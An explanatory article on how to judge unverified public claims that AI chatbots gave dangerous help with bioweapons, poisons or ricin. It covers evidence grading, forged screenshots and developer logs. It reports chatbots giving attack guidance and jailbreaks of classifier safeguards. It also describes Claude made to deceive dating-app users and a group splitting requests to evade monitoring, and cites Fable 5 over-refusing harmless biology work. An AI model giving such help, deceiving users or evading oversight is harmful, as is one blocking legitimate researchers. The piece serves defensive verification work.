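# Assessing unverified public claims that an AI model gave dangerous help

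## What a claim of dangerous help asserts

People who use, test or report on AI chatbots sometimes state in public that a chatbot helped someone with a weapon, a poison or a cyberattack. They may provide a screenshot, a full transcript or no evidence. In April 2026, Dance's New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* described several conversations about biological attacks and toxins that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had shared. That July, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. Some of them got step-by-step guides, according to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

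Whoever receives such a claim usually has to respond before anyone has established the facts. Choosing which claims to act on, how fast, and which to close is called triage, and it goes better once the claim is in pieces. Take an invented one, a social media post that reads "a chatbot told me how to make a nerve agent." It makes five assertions:

1. The exchange took place.
2. It involved the model, version and settings that the claimant (the person making the claim) names or implies.
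3. A safeguard failed, as opposed to the developer having chosen to allow the answer.
4. The answer was correct, and someone could have used it.
5. The answer gave uplift, meaning that it added to what the person could have done without the model.

Any of these can be false while others are true. For example, a real conversation can contain chemistry that does not work, and a model can give a correct answer that its developer never meant to block.

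### How a chatbot answers

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It builds an answer one piece at a time, usually picking each piece at random from the likelier candidates, so it can refuse a request on one attempt and answer the same request on the next. The odds of a refusal also depend on the earlier conversation, any instructions the company places before it, and the version of the model.

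Safeguards are the measures that a developer, the company that makes a model, uses to stop it from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model so that it is likely to refuse certain requests, and they can add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from responding when they find it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Anthropic pays outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, its bounty program had found one by May 2025, and the company patched it and paid the finder $25,000.

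### Where each assertion can fail

The first assertion fails if the claimant invented the conversation, edited it or misremembers it.

The second assertion, that the named model produced the text, is easier to get wrong honestly than most claimants realise. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, a less capable model answers it (at launch, Claude Opus 4.8), so a user who posts the result as "what Fable 5 told me" may be quoting Opus. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened. But The Register reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at an institute within the Gates Foundation, had filed a bug report describing a "silent switch" to Opus in nearly every session. Fortune (2026) reported that another Fable 5 safeguard, covering work on building frontier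 language models, was invisible to users until complaints led Anthropic to apologise and make it visible.

The difference matters because models vary widely. Researchers at Cisco, the networking company, tried to get biological-weapons information from 15 models made by five developers and succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. A post that mentions only "a chatbot" could be about a model at either end of that range.

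The third assertion depends on what the developer meant to block. In 2025 Anthropic told TIME that it was not trying to stop every misuse, only "the most pernicious", so plenty of uncomfortable answers were within its rules. The rules also change between versions, so the same answer can be a safeguard failure in one and permitted in the next. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5's successor is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software but not to write the code to exploit them. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, under the name Mythos, to vetted professionals with some safeguards lifted, so a startling answer from one of their accounts may involve no failure.

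Developers also differ in what they block and how well. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, found a gap of more than 90 percentage points between the best and worst of 52 models. A handful refused nearly everything they should have, but most gave substantive answers to at least some of the dangerous questions. Such a test measures models against its own list of what is dangerous, so it doesn't establish whether a given answer broke the developer's rules. Often only the developer can determine that.

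The fourth assertion has two parts, that the answer is accurate and that it is usable, and the first can be true without the second. The Next Web reports that biology and terrorism experts who read some of the ChatGPT conversations behind the July story judged the information "dangerously accurate". But experts quoted after the April story said that carrying out a biological attack would still take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions, according to SFist (2026). Whoever wrote the nerve-agent post probably can't judge either part, because language models write incorrect chemistry as fluently as correct chemistry.

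Uplift, the fifth assertion, depends on the baseline of tools and information a person already has. Anthropic defines it as help toward serious harm that someone could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. Uplift studies try to measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who do not. Developers contest this assertion most often. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered the April story by saying that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. That reply disputes uplift but does not address the first assertion, and it holds only for the models in question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, says that the company's newer model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". The two statements are compatible, but a reader who does not know which model a claim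 concerns cannot tell which statement applies.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, defines four words that people who report such events use loosely.

A flaw is the broadest category, defined as a set of "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The nerve-agent post describes a flaw if the first three assertions hold. The chemistry does not have to be right, because an attempt to give forbidden instructions breaks the policy even if the instructions are wrong.

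A hazard is "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident." Whether the model's answer fits that definition does depend on the chemistry, because it is hard to see what incident could follow from nonsense or a paragraph from an encyclopedia. "Vulnerability" has the same definition, but security professionals use that word where safety engineers say "hazard." The FLARE-AI form sorts reports partly by whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Such a person plainly could use help with a nerve agent, so the post, if true, describes a vulnerability as well as a hazard.

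An incident is "a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations." The chatbot's answer broke a policy, so it might already qualify under that definition. The form's question is narrower, covering only whether the flaw has already caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure. The invented post does not report an incident by that test, because nobody in it made anything or got hurt.

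Classifiers of events do not always apply the narrower test. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically labels news stories about AI. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) classifies the April story as an incident rather than a hazard, partly because police had arrested someone for planning an attack after consulting an AI. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) gives the July story the same label, but its stated reason, that users could "potentially" carry out harmful acts, describes a hazard. The OECD says that the monitor's content does not represent its official views. A count of "AI incidents" based on these labels will include some events in which no one came to harm.

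### Who decides what

Four kinds of people do triage, and they need different assertions to be true.

To decide whether to fix something, a developer mostly needs the first three, since a safeguard that failed to block a useless answer may later fail to block a useful one. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that an effective fix also requires the model, the version, the access channel (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, while most reporting forms collect only the model's name. A claim that mentions only "a chatbot" gives a developer almost nothing to work with. A developer may also act against the user. OpenAI suspended the accounts in the July story but did not notify the authorities, which the law did not require, according to The Decoder.

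An outside evaluator, such as a government testing institute or a security company, decides whether a claim is worth testing. Skilled testers have limited time, so the evaluator wants to know early whether the claim is specific enough to test.

Journalists decide whether to publish a claim and how much detail to include. They most need to verify the first assertion, and then to get an expert's view of the fourth and fifth. More convincing evidence may be more harmful to print. Dance reported that Esvelt considered some of the chats too dangerous to share.

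Governments decide whether to restrict a model. This is the bluntest of the four decisions and ought to require all five assertions. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon's chief executive told officials that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. PBS reported that Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user. The ban lasted for weeks, according to Newsday.

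### False alarms and misses

Triage can produce a false alarm, where someone acts on a claim that did not merit it, or a miss, where no one acts on a claim that did.

After a miss, the safeguard stays broken, and the next person to find the gap may want to use it. The July story suggests how long that can last. OpenAI had internally flagged its GPT-5 model as high-risk in the summer of 2025, and employees kept finding problematic answers after release, including guides that they thought a high school biology student could follow. The Decoder writes that the company nevertheless lowered the model's risk rating that fall. None of this shows that anyone carried out an attack with ChatGPT's help. The harm from a miss is usually a higher chance of something terrible, which is easy to dismiss or exaggerate.

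False alarms waste time, erode trust and push developers toward overblocking, which means refusing people with good reasons to ask. For example, The Next Web, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during an outbreak of hantavirus, a potentially fatal virus spread mainly by rodents. CDC's *Transcript* (2026) records a press briefing on a hantavirus response on June 24, 2026, but The Next Web doesn't give the date of the blocking, the version of Claude or an estimate of the time lost. The story is itself a thin claim, so it illustrates the kind of harm overblocking can do but not the extent of it.

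Famulare's case is better documented and milder. By his account, the classifier flagged a session in which he had typed only "hello", and a weaker model answered instead of Fable 5. Anthropic had accepted such errors in advance when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier and cut biology-related diversions by about 85%, though virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. OpenAI's executives, by contrast, reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because they feared blocking health researchers.

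The trade-off between missed threats and false alarms is not fixed. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that lets it carry out tasks, and found that the systems refused routine biology work while also failing to recognise many concealed threats. Refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology, so the systems could refuse an innocent task that contained an alarming keyword but accept a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. *BioTIER* found that models can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. A developer who responds to a public claim by blocking more words may therefore add false alarms without fixing the original failure.

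### When to act before the facts are in

A simple rule weighs the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *H* the harm that acting now would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting early is justified when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

Suppose the developer in the nerve-agent case could put a crude filter on a whole area of chemistry for a week, which would cost honest users $50,000 in lost work. Suppose also that, if the claim is true in all five parts, leaving the gap open for that week creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. Then *H* is $1 million, and the filter is worth having if *p* is above 5%.

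Separating the claim into its five assertions helps a reader estimate *p*. A reader might give the first assertion a 90% chance of being true, and the next four 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives about 9%, so the post as a whole is probably false. The filter is justified even at that probability, but withdrawing the model for the week, at a cost of $20 million, would not be justified even if the claim were certain to be true.

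The developer can do better still if a day of checking would settle the matter. The comparison of options below assumes that the cost and the risk are spread evenly over the week, that the filter works, and that the check costs nothing.

| Course of action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing all week | $90,000 |
| Filter all week without checking | $50,000 |
| Check for a day, then filter only if the claim holds | about $17,000 |
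| Filter at once, and lift the filter after a day if the claim fails | about $11,000 |

The last option is best because the filter takes little effort and is easy to undo. With a more disruptive measure, such as withdrawal, it would be better to check before acting.

The rule's weak point is *H*, because nobody has good figures for the chance that a chatbot's answer leads to an attack, and the result depends heavily on that guess. If the possible damage is $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the threshold for the filter drops from 5% to 0.005%, so almost any post would justify the filter. Withdrawing the model would then require only a 2% chance that the claim is true.

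## Accounts with no record of the exchange

Often the only evidence for estimating *p* is someone's account of the exchange, with no screenshot, transcript (the text of the exchange as the user supplies it) or log (the developer's own record). Such an account can make it likely that a conversation of roughly that kind took place. It is much weaker evidence of what the model wrote, since nobody can check the wording, and weaker still as evidence that the answer was correct or gave any uplift.

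The weight an account deserves when there is no record of the exchange depends partly on who gives it. The person who typed the question knows more than a police officer or colleague who heard about it later, and a virologist can spot errors in an answer about viruses that almost anyone else would miss. Details such as a date or a product name help if somebody could check them, because an investigator could use them to expose a false story. Vivid detail that no one can check doesn't help, since a liar can easily invent it. An account from a second person who saw the exchange is stronger evidence than any of this, provided they didn't hear about it from the first. People seldom invent things that hurt them, so a developer's admission that its own model failed is more credible than the same statement from a competitor.

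### Grading the source and the information

NATO's system for grading unverified intelligence reports, sometimes called the Admiralty Code, works fairly well for claims about chatbots. *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)*, the British Ministry of Defence's intelligence manual, sets it out as two separate scales, paraphrased below.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
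|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully reliable | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | May be true |
| D | Mostly unreliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

A usually reliable source's report gets B5 if it is improbable, and an unreliable source's report gets E1 if other sources confirm it. An analyst chooses the letter mainly by how accurate the source has been before, but also considers the source's motives, expertise and access to the facts. To choose the number, the analyst looks for errors and implausibilities in the report, then for other sources that support or contradict it. An F6 grade means only that there is no basis yet for judging the report, not that the report is worthless.

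The system needs two adjustments here. Most claimants have never made such a claim before, so a strict grader would give nearly all of them an F. The grades below are more lenient because a person's standing in their own field counts as a kind of track record. Each of the five assertions also needs its own number.

### David Relman's account

The April 2026 New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. Relman said that one evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to alter a notorious pathogen to resist known treatments and how to release it on a public transit system. He asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name, and he would not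 name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. He said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but not enough.

Relman saw the answers himself and knows the microbiology. He was also criticising a company that had paid him, which seems unlikely to win him more such work. These facts support a B. His basic claim, that a chatbot gave him alarming answers about a biological attack, could get a 2 because other scientists gave the newspaper transcripts of publicly released chatbots discussing similar subjects.

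The claim that the plan was sound gets a 3 at best. A microbiologist would notice bad microbiology, but the article does not mention anyone else checking that answer. The chatbot also claimed to have found a security lapse in the transit system, and Relman's training does not qualify him to judge whether the lapse was real. The claim of uplift gets a 6 because he did not compare the chatbot's help with what a person could have found elsewhere.

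A reader can conclude that in mid-2025 at least one developer probably had an unreleased model that would discuss a biological attack in detail with an expert tester. It remains unclear which developer it was, how the tester prompted the model, and whether the public ever got a model that would do the same. These gaps limit what anyone can do about the claim. The one developer able to fix the problem already knew about it because it had commissioned the test, and its competitors learned nothing they could act on.

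The account also changed as other outlets retold it. In *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, Wilkins calls the instructions "viable", which the Times article does not. Wilkins writes that Relman withheld the company's name for fear of inspiring an attack, but the Times gives the confidentiality agreement as the reason. Wilkins also presents an OpenAI comment as a response to expert testing in general, though in the original it concerned one chat from another scientist. Mugglehead's *Yet another scare* (2026) says Relman handed over transcripts. The Times wrote only that "some" of the experts had shared conversations, and did not list Relman among them.

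The British manual calls this circular reporting, in which several reports repeat one source and so seem to corroborate each other. Someone who found all three articles might think they had three sources and a transcript, but they would have only Relman's account.

### The bromide poisoning

Nobody was hurt in Relman's case. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a clinical report, describes a man who certainly was harmed, though his exchange with ChatGPT is unconfirmed. The 60-year-old arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then began to hallucinate. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and for three months had been replacing it with sodium bromide bought online. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Once he had improved, he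 told the doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT and read there that bromide can replace chloride.

B1 is the right rating for the poisoning. A dedicated test measured the bromide, the patient's high chloride reading is consistent with it (bromide falsely raises the result of the usual chloride test), and he recovered with treatment. F3 seems about right for the conversation with ChatGPT, because the only evidence for it is his own account. He had been psychotic, and on arrival he had not reported taking any supplements. The story is embarrassing, which makes it less likely that he invented it, but it also puts some of the blame on a chatbot.

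The doctors had no log of the conversation and wrote that they would never know with certainty what he had read. Judging from the dates, they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They then asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning.

That query answers the objection that ChatGPT would never suggest bromide, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT suggested it to this man. He may have used the other version, worded his question differently, or asked it after a long conversation that changed the answer. The doctors' question, as they describe it, didn't mention food, and bromide is a reasonable answer to a general question about chemistry. The doctors thought the swap he had read about was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning.

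A query like this can raise a reader's confidence in the man's account only so far, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the reader first thinks there is a 50% chance that ChatGPT would ever offer bromide in reply to such a question. If it would, the reader gives the man's account an 80% chance of being accurate, and if it would not, zero. The account then starts with a 40% chance of being accurate. The doctors' query shows that ChatGPT would offer bromide, so the estimate rises to 80%. A hundred more queries with the same result would hardly change it because, unlike the man's own chat history, they have no bearing on whether he had this conversation.

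OpenAI's response also provides no evidence of what the man read. When Live Science covered the case in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson referred the publication to the terms of use, which say ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Those terms concern who is responsible for the harm.

### The ricin arrest in Gujarat

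Sometimes the police make the claim. In 2025, officers in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor whom they accused of trying to extract ricin, a lethal toxin found in castor beans, for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. The Times dates the arrest to August, but ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, which draws on police sources, dates it to 7 November. The error is minor, but the date was one of the few details an outsider could check.

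The Times article does not specify whether an investigator read the chats on a seized device or was summarising an interrogation. OpenAI's spokesperson said that, based on public reports, the doctor had sought information already accessible online. Google's said the company did not have enough information to comment. If OpenAI could identify the account, its logs might show what the doctor asked, but its reply relied on press coverage, which relied on the police. The reply therefore does not independently confirm that the chats took place.

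Other reports make the uplift doubtful. ThePrint's source said that the doctor had not finished making the poison and that forensic scientists had yet to establish its purity, although the source thought that the process "seemed to be perfect". According to Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment based on press reports, the doctor followed detailed instructions from his handler and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and sources. Deccan Chronicle reported that he told interrogators he had been researching ricin for 15 years, which would mean that he started long before ChatGPT existed. These details also come largely from the police, and statements made under interrogation can be unreliable. If they are right, though, he had a medical degree, a handler and years of reading before he consulted a chatbot. It is fair to write that police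 say a suspect used ChatGPT in his research, but not that ChatGPT helped make ricin.

That distinction quickly disappeared in another Indian case. Days after the ricin arrest, a blast in a moving car near Delhi's Red Fort killed 12 people. ThePrint's source said investigators had found no connection between the two cases. OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), produced by an automated monitor, calls the attack an AI incident on the ground that AI's role was "pivotal". Its stated reason is that, according to an article, the accused used ChatGPT and other AI platforms to develop rockets and armed drones that were then used in the attack. That reason is hard to reconcile with a car explosion, and it cites no record of a chat.

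### A developer's remarks about a rival

In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcast ChinaTalk that his company tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had done worse than almost any other, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". Records of those tests presumably exist, but Amodei gave no model version, prompts or scores, so listeners had only his word for the result.

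Amodei is a trained biologist and was well placed to know the results. But he was talking about a rival, in an interview where he argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He added that he didn't think the models of the day were "literally dangerous in this way." That remark deserves somewhat more trust than the rest because it weakened his own case.

Independent tests have since supported part of what Amodei said. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 refused about 67% of risky questions in Chinese. The questions covered general risks such as discrimination, so this doesn't contradict what he said about weapons, but it does mean the model had some safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a US government assessment, found that DeepSeek's models were less secure overall than American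 ones.

*BioTIER* is more relevant. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the biology questions that it should have refused, the lowest share of any model tested, and the newer V4 Pro still refused fewer than 30%. However, three models from the French company Mistral refused only 9% to 10%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models did about as badly. Amodei was probably right that DeepSeek's safeguards on biology were very weak, but DeepSeek was not uniquely careless. *BioTIER* records whether a model answers, not whether the answer is accurate or hard to find elsewhere, so it doesn't establish whether the information was as sensitive as he implied.

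### What to ask when no record exists

A journalist or evaluator can often improve a bare claim by asking for details. The date matters first, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. When *BioTIER* retested four leading models after a few weeks, the refusal rates of three had changed by between 12 and 28 percentage points. The next details to get are the product through which the claimant reached the model and the user account they used, including whether it had any special access. Asking about the user account sometimes prompts the claimant to check it and find the conversation still there.

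The claimant should then write down the exact wording as far as they can remember it, starting with their own request, and mark which parts are paraphrase. Ideally, they should do this before reading any coverage of their story. An evaluator needs the wording to test the claim, but a newspaper's readers don't, and the newspaper shouldn't print it if it is dangerous.

A second witness is useful only if they had their own access to the exchange. For Relman's account, that could be another tester on the same project or the employee who received his findings. In the Gujarat case, it would be the technician who examined the doctor's devices, not another officer who attended the same briefing. Reporters should also ask the developer whether it has checked its logs or is relying on news reports.

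If none of this produces anything, an evaluator can keep the claim on file with its grade and the date, and grade it again if a similar report arrives from someone unconnected. A journalist who decides to publish should state beside the claim what evidence is missing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, files the bromide case under a headline that begins "ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests". "Reportedly" helps, but it does not tell the reader what is missing. A fuller version might read: "He described the conversation from memory. We have not seen a transcript, and the company would not say whether it had checked its records."

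## Screenshots, transcripts and company logs

Claimants who kept a record usually offer a screenshot or pasted text. Both give an investigator exact wording, which an account alone seldom does, but both are easy to fake. The table ranks common kinds of record from weakest to strongest.

| Record | What it can establish | How someone could fake or crop it | What it often omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted transcript | The wording the claimant alleges | Type or edit the text | Whatever the claimant did not paste |
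| Screenshot | The same, plus the look of a particular product | Change the page in the browser first, or generate the image | Earlier turns, account settings, exact model version |
| Screen recording | That a page displayed the text | Record a fake page, or start recording late | Account settings, anything off screen |
| Account export | A dated copy that the developer can compare with its own | Edit the downloaded file | Deleted chats, hidden instructions |
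| Programming-interface record | The request, settings and model name, as the user's software saved them | Edit the saved file | Anything a middleman added or changed |
| Share link | That the developer's website holds this conversation | Hard to alter, but the user chooses which chat to share | Custom instructions, memory, other chats |
| Developer's log | That the exchange took place, and which model answered | Only someone with access to the developer's systems could | Whatever the developer did not keep |

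Anyone can edit an exported conversation or an API record, but both rank above a screen recording because they can contain times and identifiers that the developer can check. A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the developer's website, so a journalist can check it without the developer's help. It can also expose the conversation to strangers. The Norwegian news article *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (Digi.no, 2026) links to a report that shared Claude conversations could be found through web searches. A claimant whose conversation contains a dangerous answer should send the link privately and switch it off afterwards.

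Several of the omitted items can change an answer without appearing on the screen. Custom instructions are standing requests that a user saves in the account's settings, and memory consists of notes the product carries over from earlier chats. Operator instructions come from a business building its own product on a developer's model, and users normally never see them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that the personalities were automated, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

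A genuine record can also mislead. Whoever wrote the nerve-agent post could paste a textbook page into the chatbot, ask it to turn the page into numbered steps, and crop the screenshot to show only the reply. Readers would not see that the chemistry came from the textbook.

### Forged records

On June 18, 2024, a post on X with a fake error message appeared to expose a Russian troll who had run out of credits for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's models. The post also included an instruction in Russian to argue in support of the Trump administration. OpenAI investigated, and its *Fake Russian “troll” error message* (2024) concludes that the error message could not have come from its models. The message contained invalid code and the wrong model name.

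But the person behind the account had used OpenAI's models to write earlier posts that picked arguments with strangers. An investigator who confirmed only that the account's owner used ChatGPT might have accepted the fake post as genuine. The original post got five reposts, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further and led journalists to contact OpenAI. Any programmer could have spotted the broken code, but most people who passed the story on were looking at someone else's screenshot of the post.

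A similar fake appeared later, in November 2025, when an X account posted a "thank you" letter in which the singer Addison Rae had supposedly left a ChatGPT prompt. Schenk (2025), in *Addison Rae Did NOT Leave ChatGPT Prompt In Grammys Thank You Note*, traced the image to the account, which openly labels itself as satire. People can easily share the picture without that label. The letter and the troll message are fake evidence of AI use, not of dangerous help, so they don't indicate how often people forge evidence of dangerous help. They do show that a forger needs little skill when people want to believe the story.

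Image generators have further reduced the skill needed to fake a screenshot. The German newsroom CORRECTIV asked AI assistants to produce false news reports, and one result was a fake screenshot of an article open in a web browser, according to Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News*. Notebookcheck describes a test where a model generated a whole screen, including the desktop behind the browser window. In another run, ChatGPT replied that it could not help make such a graphic, then generated it. Gemini's imitations of The New York Times and the BBC were visibly worse, with garbled text. A chat window is simpler to draw than these imitation news pages.

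Google's AI tools embed an invisible watermark called SynthID in the images they make, and fact-checkers can ask Gemini to look for it. Lead Stories' *'Farmer Vs. Activist' Dialogue Posts Are Grown With AI* (2026) did this with a series of viral images. Finding the watermark in a supposed screenshot would be strong evidence that it is fake, but its absence would mean little, because a forger can use another company's tool or change the words on a real page with the editing functions built into most browsers. A screenshot of a page edited this way has the right fonts and shows no sign of retouching.

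Developers sometimes dispute a screenshot without alleging forgery. Anthropic maintained that posted examples from Claude Fable 5 did not show a real bypass of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

### Proving where the text came from

Cryptography can provide stronger evidence than inspecting images, but an ordinary secure web connection is not enough. When a user opens a chatbot's website, the site proves its identity with a certificate and agrees on secret keys with the browser. Both sides use those keys to encrypt messages and detect tampering. The user can therefore be confident that a reply came from the site, but cannot prove it to anyone else, because the user also has the keys and could have made up a reply that passes the same checks.

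TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, gets round this by bringing in a second party, the notary, who holds part of the keys. In simplified form it works like this:

1. The user's computer and the notary's computer jointly open a connection to the chatbot's website. Each has a share of the secret keys that is useless alone. The website sees one ordinary visitor.
2. The website sends its reply, encrypted as usual.
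3. The user's computer sends the notary a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted reply, which commits the user to that exact reply. Only then does the notary release its share of the keys, too late for the user to forge anything.
4. The notary signs a statement containing the fingerprint, the website's identity and the time. It never reads the reply.
5. The user gives a journalist the signed statement and whichever parts of the reply they are willing to reveal. The journalist's software checks that those parts match the fingerprint, and any parts the user withheld show up as gaps.

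A user can do this even after the conversation has ended. If the chat is still in their account, they can reload it with a notary connected and prove that the website holds that text as part of the conversation.

The journalist still has to trust that the notary and the user did not collude, so it would be safer for a newspaper to run the notary itself. The proof also identifies only the website, not the model that produced the answer. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had silently passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and shown customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Even a perfect session proof from one of those customers would have identified Moonshot's service, and readers would have blamed Kimi for Claude's answer. A proof also would not show whether the user had dictated the answer through custom instructions,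 or whether the chemistry was right.

A developer could simplify all this by signing its answers. Its server would combine the answer, the model version, the time and a fingerprint of everything the model had received, including hidden instructions, and sign the result with a private key. Anyone could then check the signature with the matching public key, and changing a single character would make the check fail. The signature would settle the first two assertions almost completely, but not whether the answer broke the developer's rules, worked or gave any uplift. A drawback is that ordinary users could no longer deny a private conversation if someone leaked the signed copy.

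Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply to users publicly on X, so anyone who sees a screenshot of such a reply can look for the original and read the request above it. The post doesn't show hidden instructions or the exact model version. If xAI deletes it, people who hadn't already seen it have only screenshots.

Fact-checkers use the same method on other public accounts. In 2026 an image circulated that appeared to show a post from Donald Trump's Truth Social account containing an AI service's error message. Payne (2026), in *Trump's Truth Social Account Did NOT Make Post About API Service*, found no such post on the account. Because the post could have been deleted, Payne also looked for reliable reports that it had existed, and found none. The image also showed signs of copying and pasting.

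### Looking up an exchange in the logs

The developer can often settle the matter faster by checking its own records than anyone can with these methods. If it has the user's account, the product and the time of the exchange, it can compare its record with the claimant's version turn by turn. It can then check which model answered, what instructions came before the conversation, and whether a classifier flagged the conversation. A share link or request identifier makes the record quicker to find. With only a cropped screenshot, the developer would have to search many people's conversations for matching words, which is slower and raises privacy problems.

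A public claim can start such a search even if nobody files a report. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists publicly available information among the sources that lead the company's investigators to suspicious activity.

The search can fail even when the exchange was real. Developers do not keep every conversation forever, and a user may have deleted the chat or the whole account, so a claimant should ask the developer early to preserve the record. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store the content of their requests. One platform that Anthropic investigated used this arrangement to hide the work of dozens of life-science researchers. Anthropic could still work out much of what was happening, apparently because the platform's own developers also used Claude through accounts the arrangement did not cover.

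The account holder named in a company's log may also not be the person who sent the messages. Resellers offer access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not, and one reseller's account carried tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and their requests would have appeared in the log under the name of the company they stole it from. According to Anthropic, resellers often save their customers' conversations, so a reseller may still have a copy when the developer no longer does.

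Downloadable models leave the developer no log. Pearl (2026) points out in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that anyone with a powerful enough computer can run one, and that people can modify some of them so they no longer refuse. A claimant who ran a model at home can supply the exact model file and settings, but no outside party has a record of what it produced.

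Finding no record of an exchange is stronger evidence against a claim when the search was likely to find a real one. Suppose a developer thinks a claim is as likely as not to be real, and that its search would find a real exchange 95% of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability that the exchange happened drops to about 5%. If the search would find a real exchange only 60% of the time, the probability drops only to about 29%. If the customer has zero data retention, the developer doesn't keep the text, so failing to find it leaves the probability at 50%. A developer that says "we found no record" should say where it looked.

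Even a complete log contains only what people typed and what the model produced. For example, Anthropic banned a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, but could not verify the group's claim that the defence ministry funded it. A single conversation can also look harmless when it is part of a dangerous project. A group in Yemen working on guided rockets divided its requests among many sessions so that none revealed the whole purpose. Only the developer, not someone with a single transcript, could put those sessions back together.

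### The Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI

That advantage becomes a problem for the public when the developer, or someone who has worked for it, is the only source. The Wall Street Journal's investigation of July 25, 2026 is an example. According to Pearl, its sources were current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. They described ChatGPT conversations that seem to have come from ordinary use rather than tests, though Pearl notes that the Journal did not fully explain how anyone detected them.

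OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. Others were about spreading pathogens through the air and making a measles virus that could resist vaccines, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The company's comments and its decision to ban the users make it fairly certain that people asked ChatGPT for these things.

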